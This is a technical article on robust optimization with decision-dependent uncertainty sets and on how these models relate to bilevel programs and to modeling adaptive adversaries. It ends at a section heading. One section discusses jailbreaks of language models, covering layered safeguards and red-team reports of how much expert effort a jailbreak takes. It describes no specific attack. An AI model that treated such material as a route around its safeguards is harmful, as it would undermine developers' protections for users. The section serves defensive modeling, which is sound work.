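# Decision-dependent uncertainty sets in robust optimization and their use for modeling adversaries who adapt

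## Background: worst-case optimization and adversaries who react

Robust optimization is a branch of mathematical optimization for decisions that must be made before all the relevant facts are known. The decision maker specifies an uncertainty set, meaning the set of values that the unknown quantities might take, and looks for the decision whose worst outcome over that set is best. In the standard version, the set stays the same whatever the decision maker does. A newer part of the field lets the set change with the decision. That makes it a candidate for modeling adversaries, since a defender's choice often changes what an attacker can do.

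### The problem with a fixed set

Write $x$ for the decision, $X$ for the decisions on offer, $u$ for the unknown quantities, $U$ for the uncertainty set and $F(x,u)$ for the cost that results. The robust problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u \in U} \; F(x,u).$$

The inner maximization finds, for each candidate $x$, the $u$ in $U$ that makes the cost highest. The outer minimization then chooses the $x$ for which this highest cost is lowest. The unknowns can also appear in a constraint, as when a bridge has to hold under every load in $U$. The two forms are interchangeable. To move the unknowns from the cost into a constraint, we add a variable $t$, require $F(x,u) \le t$ for every $u$ in $U$, and minimize $t$.

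Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog (2015), in *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization*, list the assumptions behind the basic version. The decision maker fixes $x$ before the data are known, tolerates no violated constraint as long as the data lie in $U$, and is responsible for the consequences only in that case. This limit on responsibility matters when modeling an attacker, because a robust decision carries a guarantee only against data in $U$.

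Robust optimization is appealing partly because it needs no probabilities. Stochastic optimization, the older alternative, requires a probability distribution for the unknowns, which is often unavailable and may not even make sense for a human opponent. Another advantage is that a linear problem whose uncertainty set is a polyhedron (a shape with flat sides) can be rewritten as another linear problem, which standard software solves quickly.

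In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) compare stochastic and robust optimization using the example of an investor who spreads money over ten risky assets and wants a high expected return with a low probability of loss. Solving the exact stochastic problem at eight return levels took about 5.2 hours on a laptop that is now old, while solving 600 robust approximations took a little under ten minutes. Under the distribution assumed in the stochastic model, two of the three robust versions came close to the exact solution. When they randomly perturbed the return data by up to 2%, one of the robust versions beat the exact solution every time.

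Optimizing for the worst case leads to cautious decisions. The first published robust model, by Soyster in 1973, let every unknown take its worst value at once, which made its decisions far too conservative for many applications. Bertsimas and Sim later proposed budgeted uncertainty, which caps the total deviation of all unknowns at a budget $\Gamma$, so that only some of them can take their worst values at once.

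### Adapting within the set, and changing the set

Even with a fixed uncertainty set, the imagined opponent can react to the decision. The maximization over $u$ comes after the choice of $x$ and depends on it, so the opponent sees the decision and picks the worst point in the set for that decision. Gorissen and colleagues give a related warning that the phrase "optimizes for the worst case" is too vague, because in general there is no single worst case to find first and then plan against. In their small maximization example, a planner who commits before seeing the unknowns can guarantee a value of 2, while a planner who chooses after seeing them gets at least $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

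A road network example in *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) shows how this kind of adaptation differs from a change in the uncertainty set itself. A driver wants to get from A to B. Any road can turn out up to 50% longer than its nominal length, but a budget limits the total deviation to the equivalent of one road at its full 50%. The driver may also be able to protect one road, which reduces that road's maximum deviation from 50% to 10% of its nominal length. The lengths below come from the paper, except the worst-case length of the unprotected A–E–C–B route, which is calculated from the paper's figures.

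| Route | Nominal length | Worst-case length |
|---|---|---|
| A–C–B, no protection | 95 | 127 |
| A–E–F–G–H–B, no protection | 97.4 | 110.15 |
| A–E–C–B, no protection | 95.3 | 127.3 |
| A–E–C–B, road C–B protected | 95.3 | 108.1 |

Without protection, if the driver plans to go A–C–B, the worst case puts the whole deviation on C–B, which is 64 units long. If the driver switches to the long way round, the worst case moves to G–H, the longest road on that route at 25.5 units. The fixed set captures this change without any extension.

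Protection does something else. Once the driver protects C–B, every scenario in which that road is more than 10% longer drops out of the uncertainty set. The worst case still adapts within what remains: it uses a fifth of the budget on C–B and spends the other four fifths on E–C. But the route that had the longest worst case of the three is now the best one available. In symbols, the fixed set $U$ has given way to a decision-dependent uncertainty set $U(x)$, which the literature also calls endogenous:

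$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{u \in U(x)} \; F(x,u).$$

A problem with a decision-dependent set can be rewritten in the old form by taking one large fixed set that contains every $U(x)$ and setting the cost to minus infinity whenever $u$ lies outside $U(x)$. However, the new cost function jumps in a way that defeats the usual solution methods. The modeler must also still decide whether protecting a road limits how much the opponent can spend on it or reduces the damage that spending does. Suppose protecting C–B left the set unchanged, so that the opponent could still spend the entire budget there, but cut the damage to a fifth. The best attack on the same route would then go entirely to E–C, and the worst-case length would be 103.3 instead of 108.1. The length is greater under a spending limit because the opponent can use the leftover budget on other roads, whereas budget spent on a road with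 reduced damage is used up.

### An adversary with aims of its own

So far the opponent has wanted only to make the driver's trip as long as possible. Real opponents usually want something for themselves, and the standard tool for that is a bilevel program, an optimization problem that has a second optimization problem among its constraints. A leader commits to $x$. A follower sees $x$ and responds with whatever serves the follower best. Economists know the same arrangement as a Stackelberg game, and Beck, Ljubić and Schmidt (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to Robust Bilevel Optimization*, trace it to Heinrich von Stackelberg's work of 1934; it entered mathematical optimization only in the 1970s. In the notation used above, with $f(x,u)$ for the follower's own payoff, the follower's best responses are

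$$S(x) = \arg\max_{u \in U(x)} f(x,u),$$

and the leader minimizes $F(x,u)$ knowing that $u$ will come from $S(x)$.

This leaves a gap whenever the follower has several best responses, because they can differ a great deal in what they cost the leader. The optimistic convention takes the one that is best for the leader, and the pessimistic convention takes the one that is worst:

$$\text{optimistic: } \min_{x \in X} \min_{u \in S(x)} F(x,u), \qquad \text{pessimistic: } \min_{x \in X} \max_{u \in S(x)} F(x,u).$$

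Beck and colleagues give a small example where the leader's cost is the sum of the leader's number and the follower's number. For one setting of the data, the follower is indifferent between all values from 0 to 2.5. If the leader has chosen 1.5, the cost is 1.5 under the optimistic convention and 4 under the pessimistic one. They suggest that the optimistic convention can make sense in a strongly regulated energy market, where regulation might secure the follower's cooperation. A defender seems to have little reason to assume the same cooperation from an attacker.

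Robust optimization corresponds to the special case of a hostile follower, one whose payoff is simply the leader's cost, so that $f = F$. All best responses then cost the leader the same amount and the two conventions agree. Goerigk, Kurtz and colleagues (2025), in *Connections between Robust and Bilevel Optimization*, point out that the "second agent" in robust optimization is usually no actual decision maker, only a device for representing unknown parameters, and that its sole objective is to harm. A follower in a bilevel program can have any objective, harmful or not. (The two classes of problem convert into each other under certain conditions, but the conversions do not erase this difference in what the modeler has to specify.)

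An opponent may have aims of its own whether or not the uncertainty set depends on the decision. In the road example, suppose the delays come from a construction contractor who earns most by working on A–E, whatever the driver does. The contractor has the same options as the hostile opponent, but the driver's best choice is now A–C–B without protection, which has a length of 95. A driver who prepared for the worst case by taking A–E–C–B and protecting C–B would travel 102.95 units, and the protection would be wasted.

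Treating a self-interested follower as hostile errs on the side of caution. Every best response in $S(x)$ is also in $U(x)$, so for any given decision, a self-interested follower can never harm the leader more than a hostile one with the same options. Assuming hostility can therefore make a defense needlessly expensive, but the defender's guarantee still holds. The guarantee fails if the real opponent can do something that the modeler left out of $U(x)$.

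### Where the idea came from

Decision-dependent uncertainty began in stochastic programming. Nohadani and Sharma cite a 1998 model by Jonsbråten, Wets and Woodruff in which a firm learns an item's cost only by producing it, so the firm's choice of what to make and when also determines what it learns. In 2004, Goel and Grossmann applied a similar idea to offshore gas and oil fields of unknown size.

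The robust versions came later, mostly from particular applications. Spacey, Wiesemann and colleagues (2012) assigned segments of a computer program to different processors to cut its running time, and built decision-dependent sets to handle the unknown order of execution. Other researchers used such sets for scheduling, where the range of possible completion times depends on when a task starts, as *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) describes. In pricing problems, the uncertain demand depends on the price the seller sets.

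Michael Poss had a statistical reason to make the budget depend on the decision. A common rule sets the budget $\Gamma$ according to the total number of available items. With 1,000 roads on the map and an accepted risk of 5%, the simplest form of the rule gives a budget of about 77. A route that uses only 20 roads then gets no benefit from the budget, because all 20 can be at their worst together. In *Robust combinatorial optimization with cost uncertainty* (2013), Poss ties the budget to the number of items the decision uses, which gives about 11 for 20 roads, and shows that the probabilistic guarantee still holds. In an earlier paper, *Robust combinatorial optimization with variable budgeted uncertainty*, this idea reduced the price of robustness (the extra cost of protection) by 18% on average in knapsack problems, where one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit. On shortest-path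 and network-design problems, Poss found savings from under 1% up to 40%.

Nohadani and Sharma moved from single applications toward a general theory for linear problems. Their motivating examples are a medical test that narrows a diagnosis and a road that planners reinforce before a disaster. The field has since spread to energy networks, health care and other areas, but *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) still describes the robust branch as less mature than the stochastic one.

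Hardly any of this work was developed to model adversaries. A road has no hostile intent, and an engineer can estimate how much reinforcement will help by studying the road. For a human attacker, $U(x)$ is a claim about what people will be able to do after the defender has acted, which is much harder to check.

### Attackers of language models

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a language model from giving harmful help. Examples are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and filters on its inputs and outputs. Developers usually stack several of these safeguards, as Help Net Security describes in *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to give the harmful help anyway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found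 weaknesses in every system the institute tested, but also a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (its in-house attackers), says in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. In May 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

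Attackers who try another phrasing when one fails are adapting within a set of possible attacks. But a safeguard that increases the work from ten minutes to seven hours also removes attacks from that set for anyone with a limited effort budget (the hours, money or attempts they can use). Attackers usually want a particular piece of help rather than the greatest possible harm to the developer, so modeling them requires determining both what $U(x)$ contains and how much is lost by treating them as purely hostile.

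## Writing an uncertainty set that depends on the decision

To make an uncertainty set depend on the decision, a modeler must choose which of its limits the decision moves and how far. Researchers mostly use a handful of forms, and the simplest moves one limit at a time. Below, $u_i$ usually measures how far unknown $i$ has moved in the harmful direction, from 0 for no deviation to 1 for its worst value.

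### Caps on single unknowns

Take the budgeted set, in which the deviations together cannot exceed $\Gamma$, and let the defender pay to lower the cap on individual unknowns:

$$U(x) = \Big\{ u : \sum_i u_i \le \Gamma, \;\; 0 \le u_i \le 1 - \gamma_i x_i \Big\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the defender pays to protect item $i$ and 0 if not, and $\gamma_i$ is the fraction of the cap that the protection removes. Lefebvre and colleagues study this set and a version where each $u_i$ is either 0 or 1 and protecting an item rules out any attack on it.

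The road network from the background section has this form, with $\Gamma = 1$ and $\gamma_i = 0.8$. A road $e$ of nominal length $\bar d_e$ has actual length $\bar d_e(1 + 0.5\,u_e)$.

On the driver's best route, A–E–C–B with C–B protected, a full unit of budget would add 32 to C–B, 8 to E–C and 7.65 to A–E. The worst case therefore fills C–B up to its cap of 0.2 and puts the remaining 0.8 on E–C, and each share happens to add 6.4:

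$$15.3 + 1.4 \times 16 + 1.1 \times 64 = 108.1.$$

(The running text of Nohadani and Sharma gives 108.5, but the sum in their table is the correct one.)

How much the protection helps depends on where the leftover 0.8 can go. If the driver protects C–B and travels by A–C–B, the leftover budget goes to A–C, which is 31 units long, and the worst case is 113.8. On the long way round, the road to protect is G–H. The leftover then goes to E–F, which is nearly as long, so the worst case falls by only one unit, from 110.15 to 109.15. Both figures follow from the road lengths in the paper. The benefit of protection therefore depends largely on the adversary's second-best target, which a defender who looks only at the most exposed point would miss.

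Caps suit measures that each affect only one identifiable option, such as a filter against one type of prompt. A modeler who combines caps with a shared budget also assumes that the adversary can move blocked effort to other options without loss.

### A total budget that moves with the decision

Some measures affect how much an adversary can do overall. A limit on attempts per account, for example, constrains an attacker whatever method the attacker prefers. The knapsack form puts this dependence into the total:

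$$U(x) = \{ u \in [0,1]^n : f^\top u \le b + w^\top x \}.$$

The weight $f_i$ is how much of the adversary's resource a full deviation of unknown $i$ uses, $b$ is the budget when the defender does nothing, and $w_i$ is what decision $i$ adds to it. The defender cannot shield any single unknown. Lefebvre and colleagues assume every $w_i$ is nonnegative, so decisions can only enlarge the budget. To represent a measure that drains the attacker's resources, a modeler would use a negative weight and check that the right-hand side never falls below zero. The weights $f_i$ let the model reflect how hard each option is for the adversary, whereas a plain budget treats all options as equally hard.

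Poss's variable budget grows with the number of items the decision uses. If $x$ is a list of zeros and ones and $\|x\|$ counts the ones, the simplest version is

$$\gamma(x) = \sqrt{-2 \ln(\varepsilon)\, \|x\|},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the accepted risk that the cost exceeds its guaranteed level. The usual fixed budget has the number of all available items under the root instead. Because $\gamma(x)$ never exceeds it, the guaranteed cost can only fall.

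Experiments on road maps show where the savings come from. On a map of Iowa with 2,684 road segments, Poss randomly drew a maximum cost increase for each segment, up to eight times its normal cost, and used a tighter version of the rule above. At an accepted risk of 1%, the best guaranteed cost was 408% of the cost without uncertainty under the fixed budget and 310% under the variable one. At 10%, the variable-budget figure fell to 246%, but the fixed-budget figure fell only to 407% because that budget still covered nearly every road on the route.

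Poss also took the route that was best under the fixed budget and recalculated its cost under the variable budget. At 1% risk it came to 319%. So 89 of the 98 percentage points saved come from assessing the same route less pessimistically, and only 9 from switching to a better one. The result is therefore more useful for deciding how much money to set aside than for choosing a route.

The square root is not justified for an adversary, because it assumes that the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, so that many of them cancel in a long sum. An attacker who coordinates has no reason to let them cancel. A defender who exposes more items may still face a larger total attack, but the rate of growth would need some other justification.

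### General linear limits

Caps and budgets are both special cases of a polyhedron whose sides move with the decision:

$$U(x) = \{ u : D u \le d + \Delta x \}.$$

Each row of the matrix $D$ describes a limit on some combination of the unknowns. The vector $d$ gives the level of each limit when the defender does nothing, and the matrix $\Delta$ gives how far each decision raises or lowers it. The row for a cap has a single 1 in $D$ and $-\gamma_i$ in $\Delta$. The row for a knapsack budget has the weights $f$ in $D$ and $w$ in $\Delta$.

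The general form is useful when one decision affects several limits, perhaps in opposite directions. Neither of the simpler forms can express a defense that tightens one limit and loosens another. For example, a strict password rule makes guessing harder but leads more people to write their passwords down. That decision would have a negative entry in the row for guessing and a positive one in the row for theft of written passwords.

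Nohadani and Sharma prove that robust linear problems with such sets are NP-complete, so they can be hard to solve. The modeler also needs evidence to justify each nonzero entry of $\Delta$, which has 200 entries when there are 20 limits and 10 possible measures.

The form also has two restrictions. One is that $D$ is the same for every $x$, so a decision can move the sides of the polyhedron in or out but cannot tilt them. The decision therefore never changes the rate at which the adversary can trade one kind of deviation for another.

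The other is that effects add up. Suppose each of two filters lowers the same cap by 0.6. With both, the formula gives a cap of $1 - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2$, and since $u_i$ cannot be negative, the set is empty. An empty set has no worst case, so every robust constraint holds trivially and a solver may report the pair of filters as perfectly safe. In *Robust Optimization Under Controllable Uncertainty*, Ley, Marx and colleagues (2025) use the term "adversarial feasibility" for the requirement that some scenario always remain. One repair is to add a variable that equals 1 only if the defender uses both filters. If the filters work independently, the cap should be $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so the new variable gets an entry of $+0.36$.

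### Unknowns that exist only if a decision creates them

A factory that never runs a machine has no yield from it, and nobody can attack a plug-in that a company never installs. A fixed set nevertheless contains a value for each of these unknowns, and sometimes the phantom values do damage. Lappas and Gounaris, in *The Use of Decision-dependent Uncertainty Sets in Robust Optimization*, remove them with indicators. In the notation used so far, their set is

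$$U(x) = \{ u : D\,(v(x) \circ u) \le d + \Delta x, \;\; \underline{u} \le u \le \overline{u} \},$$

where $v(x)$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which unknowns exist under decision $x$, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. An unknown whose indicator is 0 drops out of every shared limit. They also allow yes-or-no unknowns, such as whether a drug passes a trial.

Their example of a chemical process shows what goes wrong without the indicators. At their medium level of uncertainty, the yield of a processing unit can lie between 80% and 120% of its nominal value in any period, but its average over ten periods must be at least 90%. Suppose the company runs the unit in only five of the periods. With a fixed set, the worst case assigns a yield of 120% to the five idle periods, which doesn't help the company because the unit isn't running. The ten-period average then stays above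 90% even if the yield is 80% in every period when the unit runs. With the indicators, the limit applies only to the five periods when the unit runs, so the average yield over those periods cannot fall below 90%.

Lappas and Gounaris compared the two approaches on three planning problems: the chemical process, the development of five offshore oil fields and the testing of five drugs. The table gives the best value the planner can guarantee, as a percentage of the value with no uncertainty.

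| Problem | Fixed set (low / medium / high uncertainty) | Decision-dependent set (low / medium / high uncertainty) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical process | 71 / 65 / 44 | 90 / 84 / 79 |
| Oil fields | 69 / 63 / 41 | 87 / 79 / 60 |
| Drug trials | 57 / 45 / 36 | 71 / 65 / 54 |

These differences are large, but they slightly overstate the case against fixed sets. Lappas and Gounaris built the fixed versions by setting every indicator to 1, so the table measures the harm done by phantom unknowns. A modeler restricted to a fixed set might have written one less vulnerable to them.

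In a model of an attacker, phantom options are often harmless. If the only shared limit is a ceiling on total effort, the adversary gains nothing by attacking a target that does not exist, so it spends no effort there. Phantom options cause problems when the uncertainty set contains an average, as in the chemical process, or when the modeler computed the budget from the number of conceivable targets, which is the problem Poss identified. The indicators are most useful for a defender who is still deciding what to build.

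### A fixed set passed through a map

Another approach keeps one set $S$ fixed and lets the decision determine what each of its points turns into:

$$U(x) = \{ Y(x)\,s + y(x) : s \in S \}.$$

The matrix $Y(x)$ can stretch, shrink or rotate the set, and the vector $y(x)$ shifts it. Zhang, Kamgarpour and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Optimal Control with Adjustable Uncertainty Sets*, call $S$ a primitive set. In their motivating problem, a participant in the power system is paid for reserve capacity, meaning a range of requests that it promises to meet. Unlike a defender, it wants the largest set it can handle.

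The practical attraction is that the dependence on $x$ can move out of the set and into the constraint. Suppose the decision has to satisfy $a^\top u \le \beta$ for every $u$ in $U(x)$. Substituting the map gives

$$a^\top \big( Y(x)\,s + y(x) \big) \le \beta \quad \text{for every } s \in S,$$

and the set in this condition no longer changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their setting the two versions have the same optimal value and that solutions of one translate into solutions of the other. Methods for fixed sets then apply again. The substitution helps less if the defender also chooses the exposure $a$, as the driver does by choosing a route, because products of two decisions remain.

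For an adversary, $s$ can stand for the effort spent and $u$ for the effect achieved. The road network illustrates the difference from a cap. In the version where protecting C–B reduces the damage instead of the spending, $S$ is the original budgeted set and $Y(x)$ multiplies the entry for C–B by 0.2. Looking only at the two roads that matter, the sets are

$$\text{cap: } u_{CB} \le 0.2,\;\; u_{CB} + u_{EC} \le 1; \qquad \text{map: } 5\,u_{CB} + u_{EC} \le 1,$$

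with both unknowns at least zero. Drawn on paper, the unprotected set is a triangle. The cap slices off one corner, while the map squashes the whole triangle and tilts its long side, which the general polyhedron with a constant $D$ cannot do. The point that gave 108.1, with 0.2 on C–B and 0.8 on E–C, belongs only to the capped set. So the map is the right choice when a defense makes the same effort less effective, and the cap when it makes further effort at that point impossible.

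Engineers still use the map form for power systems. Van Caelenberg, Stratigakos and Spyrou (2026), in *Network-Aware Reserve Procurement via Decision-Dependent Adaptive Robust Optimization*, plan backup capacity for a 29-node model of the British grid, where the unknowns are the errors in the wind forecast. The operator's decisions set a lower limit $\ell(x)$ and an upper limit $h(x)$ for the error at each node, and every error is a mixture of the two:

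$$u = s \circ \ell(x) + (1 - s) \circ h(x), \qquad s \in [0,1]^n.$$

One decision is how much wind power to curtail (switch off in advance), which shifts the range. Another is how much of the need for backup to leave uncovered, at a penalty of £5,000 per megawatt, which narrows the range. At one node, behind a congested transmission line, the range shrank to the single value zero in about 65% of the hours.

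Forecasts in those hours were still imperfect, but the operator had in effect paid the penalty and stopped planning for errors at that node, so the wind producers there would have to balance their own output. Although this is a legitimate choice in a reserve market, letting $U(x)$ shrink this way in a model of an attacker would be a serious mistake, because the attacker can still carry out an attack that the set leaves out.

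### Sets of probability distributions

So far each set has contained outcomes. A modeler who has some statistics about the adversary, but does not fully trust them, can work with a set of probability distributions instead. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, Fengqiao Luo and Sanjay Mehrotra write the problem as

$$\min_{x \in X} \Big\{ g(x) + \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x)} \mathbb{E}_P\big[F(x,u)\big] \Big\},$$

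where $g(x)$ is the part of the cost that involves no uncertainty. The inner maximization picks the distribution in $\mathcal{P}(x)$ with the highest expected cost, and chance then draws $u$ from that distribution.

Luo and Mehrotra work out five ways to define $\mathcal{P}(x)$. Two of them bound quantities such as the mean and the covariance, and the other three bound the distance from a reference distribution. The simplest distance to explain appears in Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Polyhedral Ambiguity*. Let $q_k$ be the observed frequency of scenario $k$ and $p_k$ its probability under a candidate distribution:

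$$\mathcal{P}(x) = \Big\{ p \ge 0 : \sum_k p_k = 1, \;\; \tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - q_k| \le \tau(x) \Big\}.$$

With $\tau(x) = 0.1$, the worst case can shift up to 10% of the probability from harmless scenarios to harmful ones. Letting this radius depend on $x$ lets a modeler account for old data being less informative about some decisions than about others. For example, a safeguard unlike any in use when the data were collected would get a larger radius.

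A decision can also move the center of the set. In Rahimian and Mehrotra (2026), in *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity*, a seller's prices determine a nominal mean demand $\mu(x)$, and the true mean has to stay within a band around it:

$$(1-\tau)\,\mu(x) \le \sum_k p_k u_k \le (1+\tau)\,\mu(x),$$

where $u_k$ is now the demand in scenario $k$. A similar condition limits the variance. Rahimian and Mehrotra compared this with sets that ignore the effect of the decision, using test problems in pricing and in the location of facilities. In the pricing problems, the average reduction in disappointment (the gap between the cost a model promises and the cost on new data) reached 65%. The cost on new data itself fell by at most 11% on average for pricing and 7% for location. Solving took 2 to 25 times as long for medium and large pricing problems,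 and 2 to 12 times as long for location. As on the Iowa road map, modeling the dependence seems to have improved the estimate of the cost more than the decision.

This form fits a defender who faces many attackers and cares about the total loss, such as a bank tracking monthly fraud losses. It fits poorly where a single successful attack would be a disaster, because an expected value gives a rare catastrophe only a small weight. The formulas above also assume a fixed list of scenarios. A decision can change the probability of each scenario, even to zero, but an attack that the modeler left off the list has probability zero under every distribution in the set.

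### Where the adversary's effort goes when one option closes

In the road network, protecting one road pushed most of the budget onto another. Ley and colleagues found a stranger version of this displacement, which they call budget deflection, where controlling one unknown is worthwhile solely because of its effect on the others.

It arises in what they call controllable uncertainty. The decision maker pays $x_i$ to narrow the range of $u_i$ around a hedging point $b_i$, as a company does when it fixes an exchange rate in advance:

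$$\phi_i(x_i)\, b_i \;\le\; u_i \;\le\; 1 - \phi_i(x_i)\,(1 - b_i).$$

The function $\phi_i$ starts at 0, which leaves the range unchanged, and can rise to at most 1, which shrinks the range to the hedging point. It can be proportional to spending, or it can flatten out like $x_i/(x_i+1)$, in which case no amount of money removes the uncertainty completely. The usual budget still caps the sum of all $u_i$. Unlike the caps on roads, this rule also raises the lower limit on $u_i$, which forces the adversary to use some of its budget on $u_i$.

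Their example can be told as a purchase. A buyer needs one unit of a good and will choose between two suppliers, or split the order, after seeing their prices. Supplier 1 charges $3 + 4u_1$ and supplier 2 charges $1 + 4u_2$, with $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. Beforehand, the buyer can pay 0.5 to fix $u_1$ at 0.5, or 1 to fix $u_2$ at 0.5. (Partial payments are possible but do not help.)

If the buyer pays no fee, the worst case is $u_1 = 0.25$ and $u_2 = 0.75$, which makes both prices 4. Fixing supplier 2's price lowers it to 3, but the fee brings the total back to 4. The best plan is to fix supplier 1's price at 5, even though the buyer will never buy from supplier 1. This uses up half of the adversary's budget, so supplier 2 can charge at most 3, and the buyer pays at most 3.5 in total, including the fee.

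Ley and colleagues say that whether deflection makes sense depends on the application. If the unknowns are random events, deflection is an artifact of the shared budget, because fixing one price does not make another more stable. Deflection may be correct if the uncertainty represents an agent with limited means whose actions the decision maker can influence by investing. They also show that deflection can be ruled out by letting payments lower only the upper limits. Every unknown the decision maker pays to control then belongs to an item in the best solution for at least one scenario. In the example, this change raises the lowest achievable total back to 4.

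Even with a real opponent, deflection works only if the opponent has a reason to waste effort. A decoy might provide one while the attacker mistakes it for a real target. An attacker who has recognized the decoy would save the effort for something else, and a lower limit on $u_i$ would then credit the defender with a deflection that doesn't happen. A modeler should probably leave out lower limits unless a specific mechanism justifies them.

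Ordinary displacement, as in the road network, is closer to how real opponents behave. The adversary sees the defense and shifts its remaining means to the best target left, which makes the defense look weaker than it would against a fixed attack. A defender who plans with an uncertainty set that includes this shift will at least consider the second-best target.

The resemblance to a strategic response is limited, though. The modeler fixes in the set the rate at which budget moves between targets, so the 0.8 that the cap frees on C–B becomes exactly 0.8 on E–C, even if the two attacks require different tools and skills. The adversary also never stops early, because the model doesn't penalize spending and counts any extra harm as a gain.

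Suppose instead that the adversary gains one point for each unit of extra length and loses 10 points for each unit of budget it uses. On the protected route, C–B still yields 32 points per unit of budget, so the adversary uses as much there as the cap allows. E–C yields only 8, less than the 10 points lost, so the adversary leaves the other 0.8 units unused. The trip is then 101.7 units long instead of 108.1. Both responses belong to the same $U(x)$, so predicting which one the adversary will choose requires knowing its payoff as well as its set of options.

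## How these models relate to bilevel programs and Stackelberg games

Goerigk and colleagues proved that robust problems with decision-dependent sets and optimistic bilevel programs can be converted into each other, but their theorems do not establish that a decision-dependent set models a strategic opponent.

A leader buys an amount of protection $x$ between 0 and 1, at a price of 1 per unit, and loses 2 for every unit of harm $u$ the follower does. Protection removes the follower's most harmful options, so the follower can only choose $u$ from 0 to $1-x$. The leader's total cost is $x + 2u$.

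A hostile follower chooses $u = 1-x$. The leader's cost is then $x + 2(1-x) = 2 - x$, so full protection ($x = 1$) is best and gives a cost of 1.

Now suppose the follower wants $u$ to be as close as possible to 0.2, with payoff $f(x,u) = -|u - 0.2|$. Protection doesn't affect this follower's choice until $x$ exceeds 0.8. The leader's cost is $x + 0.4$ up to that point and $2-x$ beyond it, which is at least 1. The leader should therefore buy no protection, for a cost of 0.4.

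The table adds the two cases where protection has no effect on the follower's options.

| Follower | Options | Best $x$ | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0 to $1-x$ | 1 | 1 |
| Hostile | 0 to 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wants 0.2 | 0 to $1-x$ | 0 | 0.4 |
| Wants 0.2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Whether the set changes with $x$ matters a lot when the follower is hostile, but makes no difference when the follower wants 0.2. A modeler who wrongly assumes a hostile follower and a fixed set from 0 to 1 would happen to choose the right $x$ for a follower who wants 0.2, but would expect five times the actual cost.

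### From a robust problem to a bilevel program

Theorem 1 of Goerigk and colleagues starts from a robust problem with the unknowns in the constraints:

$$\min_{x} \; H(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(x,u_i) \le 0 \;\; \text{for every } u_i \in U_i(x), \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

The bilevel version replaces the words "for every" with a follower who tries to break the constraints:

$$\min_{x,u} \; H(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h_i(x,u_i) \le 0 \;\; \text{for all } i, \qquad u \in \arg\max_{v} \Big\{ \sum_i h_i(x,v_i) : v_i \in U_i(x) \Big\}.$$

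The proof works because the follower's sum splits into separate terms, each with its own $v_i$ and its own set. A best reply therefore makes every constraint as hard to satisfy as its set allows, so $x$ satisfies the constraints at that reply exactly when it satisfies them everywhere in the sets. The two problems thus have the same feasible $x$ and the same objective. The optimistic convention makes no difference here, as with any hostile follower.

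In the example, the leader minimizes a variable $t$ subject to $x + 2u \le t$. The follower maximizes $x + 2u - t$ and picks $u = 1-x$, so the optimal value is again 1, as in the hostile case.

If the follower maximizes the sum of the constraints' left-hand sides, each constraint needs its own copy of the unknowns. Suppose a single $u$ between 0 and 1 appears in two constraints, $u - 0.5 \le 0$ and $-2u \le 0$. The follower maximizes $-u - 0.5$ by choosing $u = 0$, where both constraints hold. But $u = 1$ violates the first, so the robust problem is infeasible. With separate copies, the follower chooses $u = 1$ in the first constraint and finds the violation. Stein and Still (2000), in *On generalized semi-infinite optimization and bilevel optimization*, earlier used a single follower who maximizes the largest left-hand side. That also works, but the follower's objective then has kinks, so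 they switched to one follower per constraint when they needed smooth functions.

Theorem 1 also requires a worst case to exist. For this, Goerigk and colleagues assume that the functions $h_i$ are continuous in the unknowns and that each set is nonempty and compact, which here means bounded and including its own boundary. Their Example 2 shows what happens without the boundary:

$$\min_x \; x \quad \text{subject to} \quad -ux \le 1 \;\; \text{for every } u \text{ with } -2 < u < 2.$$

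The robust solution is $x = -\tfrac12$. The left-hand side is then $u/2$, which stays below 1, whereas any smaller $x$ violates the constraint for some $u$ close to 2. In the bilevel version, the follower facing $x = -\tfrac12$ wants $u$ as close to 2 as possible, but has no best reply because 2 itself is excluded. This makes $x = -\tfrac12$ infeasible in the bilevel program, and the same is true of every other $x$ except 0, where the follower is indifferent. The bilevel solution is therefore $x = 0$. If the endpoints $-2$ and 2 are included, the two solutions agree, because the follower then replies to $x = -\tfrac12$ with $u = 2$ and the constraint holds with equality.

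The same failure can occur when the set has no upper limit. Someone modeling an attacker's effort should therefore write "at most ten hours" instead of "less than ten hours" and cap every kind of effort the attacker can use.

The robust and bilevel versions also disagree when a decision makes the uncertainty set empty. The robust version accepts that decision, as with the pair of filters that together pushed a cap below zero. Stein and Still point out that the bilevel version rejects it because no reply exists. Neither result is right, but a modeler who solves both versions will notice that something is wrong with the set.

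The robust problem can also be written as a pessimistic bilevel program. In Remark 6, Goerigk and colleagues give the follower a constant objective, so every point of $U(x)$ is a best reply. The pessimistic convention then requires the leader's constraints to hold for all of these points, which is exactly the robust problem. This version doesn't need compactness because the follower doesn't have to find a worst point. Som, Thirumulanathan and Dutta (2025) likewise use worst-case robust optimization as an example of bilevel programming.

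A model can therefore represent hostility through the follower's payoff or through its rule for resolving ties. If a defender knows an attacker's options but nothing about the attacker's aims, and adopts the pessimistic convention, the defender's problem becomes ordinary robust optimization.

### From a bilevel program to a robust problem

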